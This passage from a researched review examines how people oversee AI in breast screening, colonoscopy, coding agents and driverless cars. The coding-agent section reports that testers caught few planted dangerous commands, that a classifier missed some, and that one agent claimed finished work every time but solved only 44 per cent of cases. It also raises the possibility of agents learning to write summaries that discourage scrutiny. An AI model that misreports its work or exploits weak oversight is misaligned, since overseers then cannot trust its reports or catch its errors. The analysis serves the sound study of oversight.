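| Cancers found, raw count | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, raw count | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction raised the AI group's advantage in detection from about 8 to 17.6 per cent, and changed its recall rate from clearly higher than the other group's to slightly lower. It accounted for which radiologists read each image and whether the AI had tagged it normal, and it held up in several checks. But the result depends on whether the correction captured everything that mattered in the radiologists' choice, a problem that random assignment removes. Some of the authors also work for Vara, which makes the AI. More than half of the extra detections after correction were abnormal cells that had not spread, some of which would never have become dangerous.

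PRAIM also provides rare data on what people add when an AI is nearly always right. In the AI group, the AI tagged 154,891 images as normal. Radiologists who read them found 20 cancers and recalled 1,905 women. A calculation that assumed nobody read these images still put detection 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, and recalls 15 per cent lower. Radiologists therefore added very little detection by reading these images, and they caused many false alarms.

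The radiologists may have added little partly because they saw which images the AI had tagged as normal. They typically spent 16 seconds on a tagged image and 30 on an untagged one. Radiologists without AI found 25 cancers among 107,164 images that the AI had rated normal, nearly twice the rate among radiologists with AI. That difference could be chance, and radiologists with AI did not recall fewer of the women whose images were rated normal, so it is only weak evidence that the tag made them less careful.

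### What happens when the AI is switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared how often doctors found adenomas without AI before and after they began using it. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations done without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

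The verification-capacity model would predict this if the doctors' skill had faded, but there are other explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and busier doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients were examined and had no record of how long doctors spent looking. Chance may have contributed too, since the detection rate fell most at the centre where it was initially highest, at 39.7 per cent.

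The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had previously achieved without it. Since AI has raised detection by about eight percentage points on average in trials, this fall suggests that something besides the doctors' unaided skill had changed, although this smaller difference could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same throughout.

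The doctors may also have kept their skill but used it less on days without AI. They averaged more than 27 years' experience, so a large loss of skill in three months would be surprising. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors shift their attention to other parts of the job when a tool reliably handles one part. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off. In a reply published with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as "hypothesis-generating".

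*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
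|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse once the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a modest loss is possible.

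The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, while those in the Norwegian trial had stopped, so any habit of relying on it could have worn off. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, though doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time. Together, these studies suggest that a few months' use is unlikely to cause a lasting loss of skill. It could still cause a temporary lapse in attention, and the studies provide little evidence about doctors who train with AI from the start.

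Even a temporary lapse could distort tests of AI. If researchers had compared only the Polish examinations done after AI was introduced, AI would have appeared to raise detection by about three percentage points, from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent. But detection with AI was three points lower than in the earlier period. Any trial in which the same people work both with and without AI could have this problem, including the Swedish one, whose radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. In that trial, however, radiologists without AI found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, about the rate Lång and colleagues give for the programme when they planned the trial.

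### A stethoscope that stayed in the drawer

The Swedish software automatically scored more than 99 per cent of the mammograms in its group. British family doctors in the TRICORDER trial, however, had to choose to use an AI stethoscope, which analyses heart recordings for signs of heart failure, irregular rhythm and valve disease. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) describes the device's performance in detecting these conditions as robust.

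The trial randomly assigned whole medical practices. Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that 96 practices with 701,933 patients received the stethoscopes and training, while 109 practices with 851,242 patients carried on as usual. Introducing the device did not significantly increase detection of heart failure. Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* attributes this mainly to doctors not using it consistently.

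Low use can hide a large effect. Suppose the doctors at a practice would normally diagnose 100 cases of heart failure, and they use the stethoscope only on the patients who account for ten of those cases. If the device doubles detection in those patients, from ten to 20, the practice's total rises from 100 to 110, which a trial could easily miss.

Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* reports that patients examined with the device were twice as likely to receive a diagnosis of heart failure. That figure is weaker evidence than the comparison between practices, because doctors chose whom to examine with the device. They may have chosen patients they already suspected of having heart failure, or the more thorough doctors may have used it more. The random assignment shows only the effect of giving practices the stethoscope, which is what a health service needs to know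 when deciding whether to buy it.

### Why the clinic and the laboratory disagree

In one laboratory study, AI made radiologists miss more cancers, the opposite of the Swedish result. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* had radiologists read 758 mammograms from a real screening programme, half of which showed cancer or came from women who had it.

| | Share of cancers detected | Share of other women correctly cleared |
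|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Laboratory, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Laboratory, with AI | 75% | 86% |

Cancer was so common in the laboratory that the radiologists became much more willing to report it. The AI was set up for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and its advice made them more cautious again. They raised fewer false alarms but also missed more cancers. Neither result would apply to a real screening programme. Radiologists who cleared only 67 per cent of healthy women would have recalled about 17,000 of them in the Swedish AI group, instead of 772.

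The stakes also differed, because laboratory readings could not affect patients, and the study cannot separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of how common cancer was. Clinical radiologists can also learn whether their suspicion was right from the tests that follow a recall. Hernström and colleagues suggest that this feedback may have increased radiologists' trust in the AI as the trial went on.

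Laboratory experiments also tend to leave one person alone with the AI's advice, as the vignette trials with planted errors did. The Swedish trial gave the riskiest images to two radiologists. Radiologists could send difficult cases from either risk group to a meeting where two radiologists decided together, and did so for just under 4 per cent of women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an arrangement in which a high enough AI score sends a mammogram to such a meeting even if neither radiologist found it suspicious.

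The trials tested these procedures along with the AI. A hospital that bought the software used in Sweden but let radiologists choose when to open it could not expect the Swedish results, because it would lack the rules for who looked at which image.

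## Records of coding agents and driverless cars in use

In the Swedish breast-screening trial, a risk score determined which images a second radiologist would read. People who use coding agents mostly decide for themselves which of the agent's actions to look at, and the company that runs the agent can log what these users do. Such logs show how people oversee AI outside experiments.

### Approving every step or interrupting

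In early 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, required users by default to approve each action, such as running a command. Users could also let it act without asking, watch its progress, and interrupt if something looked wrong. Requiring approval lets users stop a bad command before it runs, while an interruption may come after the agent has deleted a file.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action towards letting the agent work and interrupting when needed. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when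 it stops, and typically lasts 45 seconds.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent by watching it and stepping in when it matters. That is plausible, but the figures for automatic approval and interruption are separate averages, so the users who interrupt may not be the ones who approve automatically. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The most experienced users are also unusually active. Everyone in the data had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

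Users often interrupt coding agents for reasons other than catching an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14 per cent, the user had received enough help or wanted to do the next step herself. The interruption rate therefore does not measure the share of errors that users catch. Many interruptions are hints, which the experiments comparing people and AI rarely tested.

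The agent can also stop and ask the user a question. On complex tasks, it did this more often than users interrupted it, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches. This means the user doesn't have to notice every difficulty, but it works only when the agent recognises that it is unsure.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and in 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes mislabelled them as having human involvement. The drop is understandable, since approving hundreds of steps one by one is impractical, but it means people are less involved in the tasks where mistakes would be hardest for them to trace.

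### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests for permission, and takes this as a sign that many click without reading. The rate alone does not prove this, because a poor checker can approve fewer requests than a perfect one. If an agent asks to run 1,000 commands, four of which are dangerous, a developer who reads every request and makes no mistakes approves 99.6 per cent of them. A developer who refuses 30 harmless commands and allows all four dangerous ones approves 97 per cent.

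Two other figures make it more likely that users approve permission requests out of habit. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, so they do object when a request engages them, although they may reject a sound plan because they want something else. Sixty-two per cent of users have at some time either switched off permission requests altogether or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (direct instructions to the computer). If they silenced mostly routine requests, the ones they still see should be riskier than average, yet they approve nearly all of them.

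To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. Once in each session, the firm replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Anthropic also ran the commands through the classifier in its "auto mode", which reviews each action in place of the user.

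| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 per cent. Testers refused about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This drop is what one would expect if repeated harmless requests wear down attention.

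The testers would have added little as a second check. Together, tester and classifier would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused 15 per cent of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it allowed, so the two tended to miss the same commands. People who saw only a few selected requests might do better, but the experiment did not test that.

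Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command. These limitations weaken the comparison with the classifier, but a detection rate of 13.6 per cent on clearly dangerous commands is still strong evidence that having people approve every step is a poor safeguard.

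Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety software flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the software may have flagged a different share of sessions in each mode.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans in August 2026. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. In a blog post about the change, Willison (2026), a software developer, agrees that constant confirmation does not make people safe. He also points out that the classifier missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he asks for independent tests. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live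 systems themselves.

### What expertise adds

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80 per cent of the decisions about how to do it.

A model read each session and rated how well the user seemed to know the subject of the task, as distinct from how to program. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she tells the agent exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notices the case it gets wrong. The table compares novices with users rated intermediate or higher, adjusted for the task's kind, value, and subject, the month, and whether the user worked in software.

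| | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Success backed by evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Knowing the subject mattered more than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached evidence-backed success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for everyone else. Most of the benefit of subject knowledge came from reaching an intermediate level, and deep expertise added little more.

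The first row probably exaggerates the benefit of expertise. The model rated users' expertise partly by what they asked the agent to verify, and asking it to run tests also produces the evidence that the strictest measure requires. This problem affects the gap in partial success less, though the same kind of model judged it from the same transcripts. The researchers could not see whether anyone later used the code or whether it worked. They also did not compare these sessions with the agent working alone, so the results show that experts do better with the agent than novices do, but not how much either group adds to the agent's own performance.

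### Reviewing the finished code

Approving commands protects the user's files and systems while the agent works, but a reviewer usually checks whether the code is right after the change is finished. Teams that use auto mode rely more on that review. At Adobe and Nuro, for example, agents work through long tasks and engineers review the results. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more changes. That figure does not measure quality, and the customers keenest to adopt auto mode may have been more productive anyway. But if a team completes 25 per cent more changes with the same review hours, it has a fifth less time to review each one.

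Reviewers save time by taking shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers who oversee coding agents. The developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They had also become so distant from the code that they struggled to find and fix even simple faults. In the earlier experiment with 36 Python programmers, a reviewer who relied on the supplied tests would have missed all the defects counted.

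An agent's own report that it has finished is also an unreliable guide to whether it has solved the problem. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a set of trials in which one model submitted finished work every time but solved the problem in only 44 per cent of cases. Jarmak also points out that a reviewer can look ineffective because the screen did not show the evidence she needed. A short summary of the changed lines, for instance, may not show that the agent never tested the riskiest part, and paying the reviewer to be more careful would not help.

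Reviewers' detection rates are hard to measure from ordinary work when faults are rare. If 2 per cent of changes are faulty, a random sample of 100 contains about two faulty ones. A single miss then changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points, as Jarmak notes of automated graders. A firm needs many more known faults in its sample, and in practice it must plant them or reuse old ones.

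Review times are just as ambiguous by themselves. A reviewer who takes half as long as last year may have stopped reading, or she may have better tests and a clearer display. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. Either pattern would be a reason to test the reviewer with planted faults, but wouldn't prove that she had become careless.

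### What a driverless car asks

Driverless cars use a different arrangement, which the industry calls remote assistance. A person outside the vehicle responds when the vehicle sends a request for help. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how remote assistance works. The details below come from their replies and from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and helper.

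| Company | What remote staff can do | Delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a manoeuvre | 100–140 |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 to the helper, 80 back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 |
| Tesla | Advise, change the route or, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
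| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | 150 from the US, 250 from the Philippines |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 at worst |

The questions range from whether a passenger has left the car dirty to how to get round an obstacle. A Motional car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point stops and proposes a plan. The helper can approve it or suggest moving across two lanes to get past a blockage. In Aurora (2026) and most of the other replies, the company stresses that the helper only advises, while the vehicle's software keeps control and rejects unsafe suggestions. Waymo does have a tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph off a fast road, but had used it only in training.

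Tesla's helpers can complete the task by driving the car themselves, rather than just advising. In July, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that Tesla had filed a crash report with the US road safety regulator classifying the incident as a remote operator collision.

Waymo gave the most detail about staffing. About 70 helpers are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Each request goes to any free helper with the right training, who usually deals with it in seconds, so helpers don't each watch a fixed set of cars. Waymo says that most of the time the car resolves the problem itself before the helper answers.

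None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles request help, so outsiders cannot tell how much the vehicles depend on it. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 helpers could answer one for every three miles driven. The published staffing figures are consistent with any rate up to that, and the real rate may be far lower.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

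On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, illegally passed a school bus that was picking up children, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the car first stopped for the bus. After other vehicles went past, it sent a remote helper a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The helper answered no, and the car drove on.

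This override was harmful because the car was acting correctly until a human helper gave it wrong information. The NTSB's findings are preliminary and do not establish why she made the mistake. Markey's office wondered whether she lacked a US driving licence or had seen an outdated picture. School Bus Fleet reports that she was in Michigan, which makes the first explanation unlikely, and Waymo's typical delay from its US centres is too short for the second to explain much.

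The companies' assurance that their software ignores unsafe advice holds only when the software has enough information to recognise a helper's mistake. A car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist there. In this case, though, the car requested help because it could not confidently determine whether the bus's signals were on, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

One incident cannot show whether helpers do more good than harm at school buses. The Austin school district counted at least 19 violations by Waymo cars, and Waymo said in December 2025 that a software fault had contributed to them. Comparing the helpers with the software would require knowing how many times a helper correctly told a car to keep waiting.

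### The driver who had to watch all the time

In the older arrangement, a person in the car must watch continuously. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The operator had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and not doing enough to prevent automation complacency.

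Uber's safety driver had to keep watching a machine that rarely needs help, a job Bainbridge had described as impossible 35 years earlier. A remote helper has an easier task because the car's requests indicate when to pay attention and what to look at. Yet remote assistance would not have saved Herzberg if the car had sent no request, and when a system does not recognise a pedestrian, it has nothing to trigger a request about one.

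A person who watches the machine continuously can in principle catch a mistake it does not flag, but few people can stay alert for long enough. A person who steps in only when the machine flags a problem can stay fresh, but never sees such a mistake. Replacing continuous watching with help on request is therefore safe only if the machine's unflagged errors are already rare enough to accept.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

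Mitchell and Ghosh, of the AI company Hugging Face, and Passi, a co-author of the biology laboratory study described earlier, argued in August 2026 that "oversight degrades the overseer". They meant that the way companies now build agents undermines the people who oversee them.

They argue that a user of an agent must judge each action while doing her own work, and that the agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than she can read them. She begins to approve actions out of habit, and her skill fades in the way Bainbridge described. If the developer then treats her approvals as proof of success and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage scrutiny further.

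The planted-command test strongly supports the claim about habit. The evidence for lost skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but writing essays is quite different from reviewing an agent's work, and the colonoscopy studies did not establish a lasting loss. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility rather than a measured effect, although the experiments on training with human ratings show that the mechanism is real.

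They propose remedies for both the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them.

- **More thought at important moments.** The user records her own view before she sees the agent's, or answers a question such as what evidence would change her mind. In the heart-sound and skin studies, answering first did not improve overall accuracy.
- **Fewer decisions.** The organisation defines what the agent may do without permission, software checks whatever needs no judgement, and the user reviews related actions as one batch.
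- **Tests of the overseer.** Planted errors reveal when her attention has slipped, and a missed one can trigger a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may work to the measure.
- **Changes to the job.** Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI. The person who approves a result should not be someone who benefits from its approval.

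The last condition is hard for a lone developer to meet. Ana wants her fix to go live, so each refusal delays her own work. A firm can ask a colleague to review the finished change, but it can hardly ask one to approve every command.

The strongest reply is that people should make fewer, better-chosen interventions. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily improving safety, and that it matters more whether a person can step in. The breast-screening trial supports this, since radiologists read far fewer images without finding fewer cancers. The fact-checking experiment also supports it, since people helped most when they judged only the statements the AI was unsure about.

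Mitchell and colleagues accept much of this, as their second group of remedies shows, but they disagree that better tools will be enough. A better display cannot restore a skill that a developer no longer uses, and a system that selects which cases she reviews will leave out those where its confidence is misplaced. They also reject the idea that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because an agent acts, whereas a search engine returns pages for the user to judge. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt agents more is slight evidence that some people do adapt.

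The reply is right about step-by-step approval. The evidence for it is poor, and selective checking makes better use of reviewers' attention. But selective checking also needs two of Mitchell and colleagues' remedies. Random checks of work the system did not flag would show how many errors it misses, and regular unaided practice would give reviewers a better chance of recognising those errors.

### The errors nobody noticed

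Usage records include only the errors that somebody found. Suppose Ana reviews 200 code changes, ten of them faulty, and catches six of the faulty ones. One of the four she misses causes a failure that her team traces back to the change, and the other three go unnoticed. The team's records then list seven faults, six of which she caught, so her detection rate appears to be 86 per cent when it is actually 60 per cent. The overestimate is larger when a team looks less carefully for faults after release.

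Records also do not show what would have happened without the person. An agent that a user interrupted might have corrected itself a minute later. Waymo told Markey that its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers in the same areas over 127 million miles. Those cars had remote assistance available, so the figure measures cars and helpers together. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that this combination is what has to be acceptably safe. That is the right test for the public, but it does not show whether the helpers prevent crashes, cause them, or mostly save time.

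Companies could collect the missing counts of how often people correct the machine and how often they overrule it when it is right, without putting anyone at risk. Waymo could record the answer its car would have chosen before the helper replies, then have several trained people review the recording without time pressure and decide whether the car or the helper was right. Anthropic could invite users to let an interrupted agent continue in an isolated copy of the project, then compare the result with the user's version.
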